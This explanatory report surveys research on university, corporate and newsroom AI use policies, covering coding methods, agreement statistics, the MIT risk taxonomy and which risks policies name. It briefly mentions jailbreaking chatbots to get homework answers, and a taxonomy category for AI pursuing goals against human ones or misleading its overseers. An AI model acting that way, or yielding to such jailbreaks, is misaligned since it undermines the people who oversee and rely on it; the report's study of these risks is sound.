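# What organizational AI use policies reveal about how institutions perceive AI risk

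## What is an AI use policy, and how do researchers find the risks in one?

An AI use policy is a document in which an organization tells its members how they may use artificial intelligence (AI). A university writes one for its students and teachers, and a company or government agency writes one for its staff. Some are binding rules with penalties, but non-binding guidelines are more common. In *Silent on Code?*, Ho, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that 19 of 27 Canadian universities and polytechnics had only guidelines, while eight had a formal policy that names AI. Most such documents date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers have since collected hundreds of them to learn which risks institutions have in mind. They usually use content analysis, which means sorting passages into defined categories so that they can count and compare them.

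### From bans to lists of approved tools

The first responses were mostly restrictions. New York City's public school system, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in January 2023 over concerns about safety and accuracy, then lifted the ban that May (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban*, 2023). Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023) reports that the district was setting up an AI policy lab by October. A few universities went further. BestColleges' *These Schools and Colleges Have Banned Chat GPT and Similar AI Tools* lists two with institution-wide bans, Sciences Po in Paris and RV University in Bengaluru.

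Companies worried instead that staff would paste confidential information into chatbots run by other companies. Amazon warned its employees about this in January 2023, and JPMorgan and Bank of America reportedly banned ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI advised users to leave out confidential material, because it trained its models on what they typed. Samsung banned such chatbots in May 2023, just over a month after one of its engineers reportedly uploaded sensitive data, and threatened to fire offenders (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*).

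For *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024), researchers searched the websites of the 131 American universities with the highest level of research activity. By late November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, they had found that 116 of the universities had a policy on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) or at least mentioned it.

Many institutions then moved from deciding whether members may use AI to deciding which product they may use. An institution buys a licensed version of a chatbot, with contractual limits on what the vendor may do with the data, and steers its members towards it. The University of Toronto, for example, recommends the enterprise version of Microsoft's Copilot, saying that it better protects users who sign in with a university account. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) bars members from entering information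 that it classes as medium or high risk into tools that lack a licence agreement. Both examples come from Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI*, who read the guidelines of 43 universities in 12 countries. By October 2026, 23 of the 27 Canadian institutions that Ho and colleagues studied had published something on approved or restricted tools.

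Hennis (2026), in *Your AI Use Policy Treats Everyone The Same*, writes that New York removed AI for 600,000 pupils in 2026 while keeping it for teachers. This source is a consultancy's blog and thin evidence by itself, but it is a reason not to treat the 2023 reversal from bans to guidelines as final. Other institutions are still at an early stage. According to Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), in July 2026 a committee there was about to draft policy templates for teachers, and the university had not yet decided whether it wanted a common baseline.

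### Which documents count

Organizations write about AI risk for several audiences, and anyone counting the risks they mention needs to consider which audience a document is for. A use policy is written for members, who have to follow its rules, so its writers have reason to name the risks that members can cause or prevent, such as a leaked file or a dishonest essay.

Companies write risk disclosures for investors. Every public company in the United States must file an annual report called a 10-K, whose Risk Factors section must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) explains that a false or incomplete filing can lead to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, private lawsuits or criminal charges. Lawyers therefore have a motive to list anything that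 might cost the company money, even if employees can do nothing about it.

AI developers such as OpenAI set conditions of service for their customers, usually called usage policies. These forbid uses such as fraud and building weapons, and a customer who ignores them may lose their account. Much of a usage policy deals with misuse because the developer serves millions of strangers. A university writes for its own students, so its passage on weapons is understandably short.

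Studies do not always separate these documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gathered 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Of these, 223 were annual reports and only 45 were corporate policies. The researchers excluded internal staff policies unless a company had deliberately made them public. Their results are therefore good evidence of what large companies acknowledge in public, but poor evidence of what they tell their employees.

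Even within universities, it is unclear what counts as an AI use policy. Mak, Clear and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI*, observe that the research literature has no settled definition of a "policy document". They included any institution-wide document that discusses or regulates AI in education and addresses students or teachers. Their definition covers both a misconduct code from the University of Utah and a statement from the University of Glasgow that it would rather teach students to use AI tools well than prohibit them. A researcher who included only enforceable rules would exclude the Glasgow statement, and would probably count fewer worries about learning and more about plagiarism.

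### How a content analysis proceeds

The study by Ng and colleagues shows the steps well because they documented each one. Between June and December 2024, they looked for public, English-language, university-level guidelines on generative AI from the top 100 universities in the QS World University Rankings and two highly ranked regional universities (Cape Town and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology). They shuffled the universities so that American and British ones would not dominate the early reading, and coded them in batches. They stopped at 43 universities, when further documents no longer produced new categories, a point qualitative researchers call saturation.

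The team then built a codebook, a list of categories with a definition for each. Three researchers independently read the guidelines of 15 universities and noted every relevant concept. The whole team compared notes, merged overlapping categories and tried the result on three more universities' guidelines to settle ambiguous cases. Two researchers then separately applied the finished codebook to 22 further guidelines. This tested the definitions, because if two trained people cannot agree on whether a paragraph concerns privacy, the category is too vaguely defined to count reliably.

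Counts mean little until this is done. Ng and colleagues could then report, for instance, that 30 universities' guidelines discuss personal or sensitive information. A count also depends on how much a document must say about a risk to be counted. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave federal documents a 1 if the risk was absent, a 2 if it was mentioned briefly, and a 3 if the text included specific measures, typically in a paragraph or more. They counted a description of oversight arrangements as coverage of "governance failure" only if the text explained how those arrangements might fail. The choice of threshold can change the count considerably. Using a similar scale, Ho and colleagues found guidance on how to cite AI at 24 of their 27 institutions, but only six gave it more than a mention.

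Some policies give no clear answer, and studies differ on how to score them. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2023) gave each university points for its stance on AI and scored "undecided or unclear" as zero, a neutral position. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), which tested Australian universities' policies against short invented cases, kept "indeterminate" as a separate category, on the grounds that a missing answer is not a degree of severity. The second approach seems better, because a shared score of zero would hide the difference between a university that has not made up its mind and one that has deliberately left the matter to its teachers.

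### Where the categories come from

Ng and colleagues built their codebook inductively, drawing its categories from the documents themselves. Mak and colleagues did the same, reading 21 policies and adding a category whenever a new ethical issue appeared. An inductive codebook closely follows the concerns of the policies' writers, but two teams will produce different lists, so their counts will not be comparable. A fixed codebook comes from outside the documents, so researchers can apply the same categories to a university handbook and a federal regulation, even if some fit awkwardly. They can also record that a listed risk is missing from a policy, though this does not establish what the omission means.

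The most widely used fixed list here is the MIT risk taxonomy. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and grouped them by kind of harm. The current version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
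| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities of AI systems |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
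| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

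Several of these labels can mislead a reader who sees only the heading. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" in domain 5 concerns people who hand over their decisions or lose the ability to make them. The risk that an AI system takes consequential actions that nobody approved belongs mainly in domain 7, as does an AI system that misleads its overseers in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot that invents a reference by mistake falls under domain 3. The definition of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" includes cheating and AI-assisted plagiarism, so a coder who follows the taxonomy will file a rule against undeclared chatbot essays under domain 4, "malicious actors and misuse", alongside cyberattacks. In a study of university policies, a high count in domain 4 may therefore reflect only concern about cheating on coursework.

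The taxonomy also has no natural category for risks to the organization itself, such as a lawsuit or a competitor with better software. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore derived four broad categories from company filings (legal, competitive, reputational and societal) and used the MIT list only to subdivide the societal one.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders can apply their categories reliably. Saeri and colleagues partly address this, although their team overlaps with the one that built the taxonomy. They measured how closely two people agreed on a passage's subdomains by dividing the number of labels both had used by the number either had used. Average agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across pairs of human coders, so small differences between neighbouring subdomains are weak evidence.

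### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of passages on which two coders made the same choice. It flatters them, because two people who labelled passages at random would also agree some of the time. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

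A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders did no better than chance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reported both raw agreement and kappa for their four categories. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the chance agreement, which they did not report: (observed agreement − kappa) ÷ (1 − kappa). This is (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), or 50%, for legal risks and (0.955 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 82%, for reputational risks.

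| Risk label | Observed agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 90% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Competitive | 82% | 0.60 | about 55% |
| Reputational | 95.5% | 0.75 | about 82% |
| Societal | 93% | 0.82 | about 61% |

The coders agreed more often about reputational risks than about legal ones, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is lower for reputational risks because they are rare. If two coders each applied a label to 10 of every 100 sentences at random, both would label about one sentence and both would leave about 81 unlabeled, so they would agree on about 82%. If each labeled half of the sentences at random, they would agree on only about 50%. A coder who never used the reputational label would still agree 90% of the time with a colleague who used it on one sentence in ten, and kappa would be zero. Raw agreement is therefore least informative for rare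 labels, including those for risks that institutions seldom mention.

How high a kappa should be is a matter of convention. Ng and colleagues obtained 0.65 and called it "substantial". *A Systematic Review of Generative AI for Teaching and Learning Practice* (2024) reports 0.659 and calls it "good", on a scale where "excellent" starts above 0.75. The number is therefore more informative than the label. A high kappa also doesn't show that the codebook is right, because two coders who both wrongly file plagiarism under malicious misuse will still agree perfectly.

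### Counting words and reading by machine

Close reading limits a study to a few dozen documents, or a few hundred with a large team. Keyword counts remove that limit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 company filings for terms such as "machine learning" and got over 110,000 matches. They checked 385 matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI. That check measures precision, the share of matches that are genuine, but not recall, the share of relevant passages that the search caught. The search could have missed a company that wrote about "automated decisions", for example. A keyword match also doesn't show what a sentence is for. The team closely read 495 matched sentences from AI-related risk statements, and 51 were section headings or remarks too vague to describe a risk.

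Another method is topic modelling, in which an algorithm finds groups of words that tend to occur together across many documents, and the researcher then examines and names each group. Nobody has to write a codebook first. But because the groups are based on vocabulary, a passage that recommends a tool for its privacy protections may be grouped with one that warns of a privacy breach. A theme that appears in only a handful of sentences may not form a group at all, so the method is poor at detecting rarely mentioned risks.

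More recently, researchers have used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to do the reading. Saeri and colleagues had a model classify about 7,000 passages and compared it with human coders on a random sample of 500. On whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, agreement between model and human, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between humans. A person then reviewed every final judgement about a company. These results suggest that a current model reads at least as consistently as a trained assistant, and the low end of the human range shows that hand coding is not fully reliable either.

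Ho and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude both to find the documents and to code them, then had the same system recode eight institutions. The two passes agreed on 191 of 216 codes. As the researchers point out, this shows that the coding was consistent but not that it was valid, since a system can repeat its own mistakes. Of the 22 changes on graded items, 21 were upward, because the first pass had relied partly on search extracts, which made the guidance look thinner than it was, while the second used full documents. The team then went back and read the main documents of the remaining institutions in full. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* used a stronger check, a second human coder who worked without AI assistance.

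### What the samples miss

Almost every study relies on documents that anyone can download. This is a moderate limitation for research on universities, which publish a lot but keep some pages behind a login, and a severe one for research on companies. Samsung's ban became known through an internal memo, and most staff policies never become public, which is one reason researchers so often use investor filings instead.

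The samples also lean towards prominent institutions. Mak and colleagues give two reasons for this: top-ranked universities put more of their policies online, and they tend to respond early, so others may copy them. Both are sensible reasons to start there, but the results then describe rich, research-intensive institutions. Language limits the samples further, as Ng and colleagues searched only in English and ended up with no university from South America. Mak and colleagues tried to broaden their geographic coverage by asking contacts around the world for policies, but their sample of 21 then depended partly on whom they knew.

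Studies that collect only university-wide documents also miss the rules that individual departments set. News For Wombats' *Our AI policy* (2026), a blog post by an academic who drafted one department's rules for theses, describes a ban on using AI even to format a list of references. Students may still use sentence-level grammar suggestions if they accept or reject each one.

Finally, policy pages change over time. That department approved its rules on condition that it would revisit them the following year. Ng and colleagues gathered their documents over seven months, so a university whose page they collected early could have rewritten it before they finished. Ho and colleagues retrieved everything on one day, 1 October 2026, so their institutions can be compared with one another, but their counts describe only that date.

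## Which risks do university policies name?

Universities most often name dishonest coursework, leaks of confidential data and false AI output. Copyright and bias come next, followed by unequal access and over-reliance on AI. This order is approximate, because the main studies all use different codebooks. False output ranks near the top in most of these studies and almost at the bottom in one.

### The main counts

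Most of the evidence comes from universities' first response to ChatGPT. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* covers 2023 guidance from 116 American research universities. For *Leveraging Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), Christ-Brendemühl obtained guidelines from 67 of 145 German universities by the end of October 2023. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academic Research* (2025), by Johri, Ganguly and colleagues, covers advice for researchers rather than students, collected from 30 American research universities in July and August 2024.

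*Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent count, covering 694 documents from 101 highly ranked American universities. Two researchers read 150 of them and identified nine recurring rules for students. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then searched the whole collection for those rules. A researcher checked 342 of their labels and confirmed 331. Nobody checked how many relevant passages the agents missed, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

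| Study | Dishonest work | Data exposure | False output | Bias | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (116 US universities, 2023) | – | 60% | – | 52%, with unequal access | – |
| Christ-Brendemühl (67 German universities, 2023) | 31% | 28% | 54% | – | – |
| Johri and colleagues (30 US universities, advice for researchers, 2024) | 80% | 87% | 90% | 77% | 83% |
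| Mehreen and colleagues (101 US universities, 2026) | 76% | 91% | 97%, with bias | – | – |

A dash means the study gives no separate figure. The rows do not show a trend, partly because the studies cover different amounts of text. In the 2026 study, a university counts as having a rule if any document from any of its offices contains it, and the median university had six documents. The 2023 study had 141 documents for 116 universities. Some of the rise in data warnings from 60% to 91% may therefore be due only to universities publishing more pages.

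Universities can name many risks of generative AI and still favour it. Christ-Brendemühl found that 56.7% of the German guidelines present its opportunities as greater than its risks, while 13.4% present the risks as greater. Another 10.4% are balanced, and the rest take no position. These figures cover only universities that had written guidelines within a year of ChatGPT's release. The 78 that had none, or did not share them, may have been less enthusiastic.

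### Academic integrity

Universities deal with dishonest coursework mainly through rules, so a study that counts only warnings will underestimate their concern. Only 31.3% of the German guidelines list plagiarism and deception among the risks of AI, fewer than list false output. But academic integrity ranks first in their rules, with 55.2% treating undeclared AI use as a possible attempt to deceive and 74.6% requiring students to declare AI as an aid.

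The American figures follow a similar pattern. The 76% in the table refers to the 77 universities that call it dishonest to pass off AI-generated content as one's own. More universities (93) require that submitted work be the student's own, and 96 ask students to disclose their use of AI.

Mak and colleagues plausibly suggest that academic integrity is so prominent because universities already had rules on plagiarism and misconduct and could respond to ChatGPT by extending them. However, *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* cites a 2024 analysis of 142 policies in which Perkins and Roe found that the language on integrity rarely addressed generative AI, and recommended that policies name it.

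Concern about cheating has seldom led to a general ban. In the 2026 study, 91 of 101 universities have a passage forbidding students to generate any content with AI, but one sample clause requires students to get permission "from me", even though the researchers excluded individual teachers' syllabuses. At least some of these passages must therefore be model wording that a university offers to teachers, who can choose a strict or lenient version.

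Studies that classify universities' overall positions on AI find few bans. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, coded 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British, and found that four prohibit AI by default. That figure is rough because Ansari was the only human coder and about ten of the documents come from publishers and journal editors. In a comparison of three countries, Li and colleagues found no university that explicitly prohibits generative AI.

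### Data privacy and security

Over 90% of the American universities studied by Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) emphasized data security in their AI guidelines. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* covers institution-wide guidelines issued by November 2024 at leading universities in the United States, Japan and China. All 31 American universities had guidelines, as did 27 of the 37 in Japan, but only six of the 42 in China. Japanese universities also concentrated on security and copyright, and wrote less about social and cultural risks. The Chinese guidelines covered a comparatively wide range of concerns, but with only six universities, each one accounts for about 17 percentage points.

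The usual worry is that a chatbot's provider will keep what people type and use it to train later models, which might then reveal it to others. Ng and colleagues examine this worry most closely in their 43-university study. An earlier version, *Analyzing Security and Privacy Challenges in Generative AI Usage Guidelines* (Ng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), quotes many of the policy clauses. For example, Delft University of Technology warns about training on users' input, and the National University of Singapore points out that people must often create an account and accept the provider's terms before typing anything.

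These warnings are often hard to apply because universities disagree on which data the warnings cover. The California Institute of Technology gives examples, including unpublished research and personnel records. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore forbids "confidential or sensitive information" and refers readers to a national law and a separate university policy. Some guidelines use "proprietary", "confidential" and "restricted" without explaining the difference.

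A university's rules on what information people may enter can also vary by AI product. The University of California, Berkeley allows its members to enter medium-sensitivity information into Google's Gemini but only low-sensitivity information into Microsoft's Copilot. Ng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect different contracts with the two companies. Staff therefore have to know both how the university classifies a file and which tools it has approved for that class.

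Guidance for researchers is more specific about which information is at risk. Of the 30 universities that Johri and colleagues studied, 18 warn against entering personally identifying information into AI tools, 17 mention unpublished research and 10 mention data about study participants. A researcher who pastes interview transcripts into an AI tool, for instance, might expose participants who had been promised anonymity.

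Universities write much less about attacks on AI systems or attacks that use them. Ng and colleagues found some exceptions. The University of Edinburgh warns that AI can write code with security flaws, and Carnegie Mellon University mentions that AI can make phishing emails more convincing. Cornell University discusses jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its restrictions, but treats it as a question of academic integrity, giving the example of a student who uses it to get homework answers.

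The risks that university guidelines name also depend on the reader's role. The University of North Texas summarizes a 2025 study by An, Yu and James, which found that guidance for students centres on academic integrity, asking the teacher, and the limits and risks of AI. Privacy and data protection is a main theme only in guidance for administrators. A study that collects only documents for students may therefore miss some of what the university has published about data.

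### Copyright, bias and unequal access

Copyright is difficult to rank because universities use the word for several different problems. One is that a chatbot may reproduce protected material, which Edinburgh warns about for code. Another is that a member of the university may upload somebody else's work without permission. The third concerns researchers' own rights, and the University of Pennsylvania advises against uploading confidential or proprietary information before seeking patent or copyright protection. Li and colleagues found that universities in all three countries consistently raise copyright infringement. In the guidance for researchers, 23 of 30 universities discuss the legal consequences of AI use, a category that includes copyright, liability and misconduct. These findings place copyright above unequal access, but they don't show whether it ranks above or below bias.

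Bias appears in the guidance for researchers at 23 of the 30 universities, and Li and colleagues report a heightened awareness of bias and discrimination in the United States. Most of the statements are general, explaining that the models learned from text by people with prejudices and may repeat those prejudices. In the 2023 study, some universities also warned that biased output could harm students from underrepresented groups.

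The same study counts unequal access together with bias, under "diversity, equity and inclusion", and found the combined theme at 60 of 116 universities (52%). A university was counted if it mentioned either subject, so fewer than 52% may have mentioned access. The concerns about access were mainly for students who could not pay for a subscription, lacked a reliable internet connection or used screen readers that did not work with the tools. Some universities also noted that AI can help students who are not writing in their first language. Li and colleagues found that Japanese universities rarely discuss the gap between people with and without access to AI.

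### Over-reliance

The studies appear to contradict each other on over-reliance on AI. Li and colleagues report that American universities rarely discuss it explicitly, whereas Johri and colleagues found it at 25 of 30 universities. Mak and colleagues describe possible harm to students' learning as a common topic.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of over-reliance. Johri and colleagues counted warnings against trusting AI without understanding its limits and possible errors. These are close to warnings about false output, since a researcher who follows either will check the output. In the policies that Mak and colleagues read, the concern is that students who hand their work to AI will not learn to write or think for themselves, which could happen even if every answer were correct. Li and colleagues listed over-reliance separately from educational risks and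 found that American guidelines rarely mentioned either.

Over-reliance therefore ranks last only if a study looks for the term itself or for lasting dependence on AI. The broader idea that AI can get in the way of learning is more common, and policies often present it as advice to teachers. In the 2023 study, 63 of 116 universities suggested ways to design assignments that discourage students from using AI.

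### False output and the Madrid study

One study found far fewer warnings about false output than others did. In *Beyond Detection*, Díaz, Linio and colleagues (2026) at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid coded 91 university policies for 12 themes. They found "accuracy verification / hallucinations" in only three policies and data protection in 13. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact, such as an invented reference.) The same warning appears in over half of the German guidelines, 90% of the American guidance for researchers, and most of the policies that Mak and colleagues read.

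The kind of institution may explain the gap better than geography or age. The American studies in the table sampled research universities or highly ranked ones, whereas three named people and eight anonymous contributors compiled these 91 policies on an online noticeboard run by a teaching centre at Western University. Smaller colleges may have published less, although Díaz and colleagues do not break down their results by type of university. Geography cannot explain the gap, because 75 of the 91 policies are American. Age alone is not enough either, because the reference for the noticeboard is dated 2023, the same year as the German guidelines.

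The number of documents per university makes some difference, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that each document has the same chance of mentioning false output as a Madrid policy, 3 in 91 or about 3.3%, and that documents are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of six documents mentions it would then be:

1 − (1 − 0.033)⁶ ≈ 18%

The 2026 study found its related rule at 97% of universities. If each university had six independent documents, about 44% of all documents would have to contain the rule to produce that figure. Having more documents per university therefore explains only a small part of the difference, unless the documents in the Madrid collection are also much shorter.

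Díaz and colleagues report low counts for almost everything. Data protection appears in 14% of their policies, compared with 60% of American research universities in 2023. Leaving decisions to the teacher appears in 33%, compared with about 70% of the American universities that Li and colleagues studied. Díaz and colleagues do not report how long the policies were, or whether they coded the full policies or only what contributors had posted on the noticeboard. Short texts or strict coding would lower all of their counts.

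The shortfall is larger for false output, where the Madrid figure is about a sixteenth of the German one, than for data protection, where it is about a quarter of the American one. This suggests that the Madrid category for false output was also narrow. Mehreen and colleagues counted any passage that makes students answerable for inaccurate, biased or unethical AI content. "You are responsible for what you submit" might qualify under their rule but not under a theme called "accuracy verification". Díaz and colleagues do not define their themes or report a test of agreement between coders, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

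Another of their counts raises similar doubts. They tagged 14 policies with "total prohibition" but placed only ten universities in their "restrictive" group, so at least four of those policies must come from universities they didn't classify as restrictive. Perhaps they also applied the tag to policies that let teachers choose a "no AI" option.

The figure of three most likely reflects thin texts and narrow coding, and partly the kind of university. Only recoding the 91 full policies would show how much each factor matters. The figure is weak evidence that universities overlook false output, and the other studies provide better evidence.

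### How risks become duties

Policies usually turn a named risk into something people must do or avoid. The examples in this table come from Christ-Brendemühl, Ng and colleagues, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, and *Understanding Generative AI Tools*, guidance from Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada.

| Risk | Usual duty | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest work | Ask permission and declare use | Students | Göttingen treats a missing or incorrect entry in the declaration as an attempt to deceive |
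| Data exposure | Enter no personal or confidential data | Everyone | Harvard rules out confidential data, including student records and unpublished research |
| False or biased output | Check it before using it | Students and researchers | The University of California, Los Angeles expects users to review output closely |
| Copyright | Do not upload protected work | Teachers and researchers | Wilfrid Laurier bars teachers from submitting students' work to unapproved tools |
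| Unequal access | Offer an alternative | Teachers | Maryland advises having a plan for students who need to opt out |
| Over-reliance | Redesign assignments | Teachers | George Mason suggests assessing work in stages, with feedback |

The most common duty is to ask the teacher. All 101 universities in the 2026 study have a passage that refers students to their instructor for approval. The consequences for a student who doesn't ask depend on the university's default rule. According to Mak and colleagues, an analysis by Wang and colleagues found that 57 of the top 100 American universities left the decision to the teacher. Of those, 27 treated AI use as dishonest unless the teacher had expressly allowed it, and only one university permitted AI unless the teacher objected.

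Asking for permission to use AI also has drawbacks. Mehreen and colleagues interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers from American universities about the nine rules. One student chose not to ask because they feared being told to stop while everyone else carried on. A teacher thought the permission rule was reasonable but unworkable in a class of 200.

Teachers also have to enforce the duty to declare, but have few ways to do so. Software that claims to detect AI-written text is unreliable, and universities increasingly tell staff so. In 2023, 51 of the 116 American research universities discouraged teachers from using it, while 27 listed detectors or gave guidance on them. Ansari found that 23 of the 55 documents take a position on detectors, with 16 rejecting them and one requiring them.

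Using AI detectors can also conflict with the rules on data. The University of British Columbia tells instructors not to run student work through a detector if the work contains the student's name or other personal information. A teacher who suspects undeclared AI use may therefore have to rely on judgement or an oral examination. Ansari found that 21 of the 55 documents refer to oral checks or checks on how the student produced the work.

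The wording of a duty may affect whether students comply with it. Some interviewees said they hid their use of AI, or expected lower marks if they admitted it, and they connected this with rules worded in terms of dishonesty and penalties. They found it easier to accept a rule that made them responsible for errors in whatever they submitted. Forty interviews cannot show how common these reactions are. Ansari also notes, from limited evidence, that many students do not complete the declarations their universities require. A declaration may also reveal little. Four of the teachers complained that they could not tell from a one-sentence statement what the student had used AI for.

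Students who read only their university's page about cheating could easily miss the rule about protecting data. Of the 31 universities whose IT departments had published guidance, 30 stated the rule there. Academic integrity offices concentrated on penalties, which appeared at 17 of 23. In the interviews, where participants chose which rules to discuss, only two teachers and five students picked the one about data.

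Universities take on some duties themselves, such as reviewing products and paying for licensed ones, which protects data better than a warning can. The University of Michigan provides its own chatbot for free, which also helps students who cannot afford a subscription. Members still have to classify their data and check the output when they use a licensed product. Ng and colleagues found that universities mostly pass responsibility to individuals, sometimes including technical tasks such as encrypting sensitive files.

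Researchers are in much the same position. At 28 of the 30 universities that Johri and colleagues studied, researchers decide whether to use AI and must also keep up with the rules of funders and publishers. Only eight universities describe a procedure for acquiring AI tools. Twenty specify who is accountable for how a project uses AI, but only seven of those also advise lead researchers to discuss responsible use with their teams.

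## Which risks do companies name to employees and to investors?

Companies' rules for employees mostly concern confidential data and unchecked AI output. In their filings for investors, companies write more about new laws, competitors, cyberattacks and damage to their reputations. The evidence on what companies tell investors is much stronger, because filings are public and most staff policies are not.

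### The industry guidelines

Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*, analysed 160 documents on generative AI from 14 industries, 30 from technology companies and ten from each of the other industries. They used a company's official guidelines if they could find them, otherwise a statement on its website, and failing that, an interview with one of its leaders in a prominent news outlet. They replaced companies that had none of these, so the collection cannot show what share of companies have a policy.

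Only five of the 160 document titles in the researchers' list clearly concern what employees may do with AI. They cover Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Japanese bank Mizuho, the consultancy McKinsey and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu. The researchers describe the documents as official guidelines, but four of these five titles read like news headlines, such as "Mizuho permits 45,000 employees to use generative AI". About eight more titles are ambiguous. For example, the "AI workplace use policy" from Rocket Lawyer, an online legal service, might be for its own staff or a model for its customers. Even if all the ambiguous documents were staff rules, they and the five clear ones would make up less than a tenth of the collection.

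About 30 titles refer to principles, ethics or "responsible AI", including those from Google and the bank HSBC. Such statements describe in general terms how a company intends to develop or use AI, for an audience that includes the public. Most of the remaining documents appear from their titles to be product announcements, strategy papers, interviews or terms for customers. The entry for an Egyptian construction company is the national AI strategy of the United Arab Emirates. "Artificial intelligence at CSL", a page from the biotechnology company, appears under two industries.

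Jiao and colleagues counted words in these documents rather than coding them for risks. "Privacy" occurs 227 times in the ten documents from legal services, while "misinformation" occurs 19 times in the whole collection and "disclosure" only 14. They conclude that companies should give disclosure more emphasis. That may be good advice, but the count is weak support for it, since a company can require staff to label AI-generated text without using the word "disclosure". The privacy figure may be too high because one of the ten legal documents is about data protection and privacy legislation and could account for much of the total.

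A companion paper, *IGGA* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025), reports that the collection contains 104,565 words, or about 650 per document. It also compares the industries' vocabulary on a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same words in the same proportions, with more weight on distinctive words. Technology, publishing and pharmaceuticals score between 0.60 and 0.71 with one another, but construction and translation score 0.26. These scores probably reflect the companies' businesses more than their views of risk, because a translation agency will write about languages and a builder about infrastructure in either case.

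The few staff rules in the collection are mainly about confidentiality. JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT to protect sensitive financial information, and Banco de la Nación Argentina limited the use of OpenAI's tools to protect proprietary data. Mizuho had similar concerns about privacy but gave its employees access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft service for businesses. Universities faced the same choice between restriction and an approved product.

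The two papers cite surveys in which 21% and 26% of organizations had a policy on generative AI, so many companies had no rules to collect. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, reviewed the public disclosures of 3,048 US companies for *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) and found that publishing a formal AI policy was still unusual. Only 245 companies (8%) disclosed that their board oversees AI.

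### News organizations and universities

News organizations are easier to study because many publish the rules their journalists follow. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) compares the AI policies of ten European news organizations, including the BBC, the Financial Times and Der Spiegel, with those of ten European universities. It concentrates on themes that at least two organizations in the same field raised.

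| Theme | News organizations (of 10) | Universities (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of AI output | 10 | 8 |
| Declaring the use of AI | 9 | 8 |
| Factual errors | 6 | 9 |
| Personal and sensitive data | 5 | 9 |
| Copyright | 5 | 8 |
| Bias | 5 | 5 |
| Unequal access to AI | 0 or 1 | 4 |

These figures come from the researchers' tables, which differ slightly from their text. According to the text, all ten news organizations require staff to declare AI use, and only four have explicit policies on sensitive data.

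Newsrooms name false output as a risk less often than universities do, but this may understate their concern. All ten require a person to oversee what AI produces, and Der Spiegel and the Dutch news agency ANP require explicit editorial approval before publication. Editors checked articles for errors long before ChatGPT, so a newsroom can deal with false output by extending that practice to AI, much as universities extended their plagiarism rules. Only the BBC also specifically requires staff to assess AI-generated content for "accuracy and reliability".

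Both groups usually require people to declare AI use, but for different readers. Students' declarations help teachers judge whose work an essay is, while newspapers use labels to tell the public how they made an article or picture. The Financial Times also keeps an internal register of its AI use, which could help its editors trace the source of a mistake.

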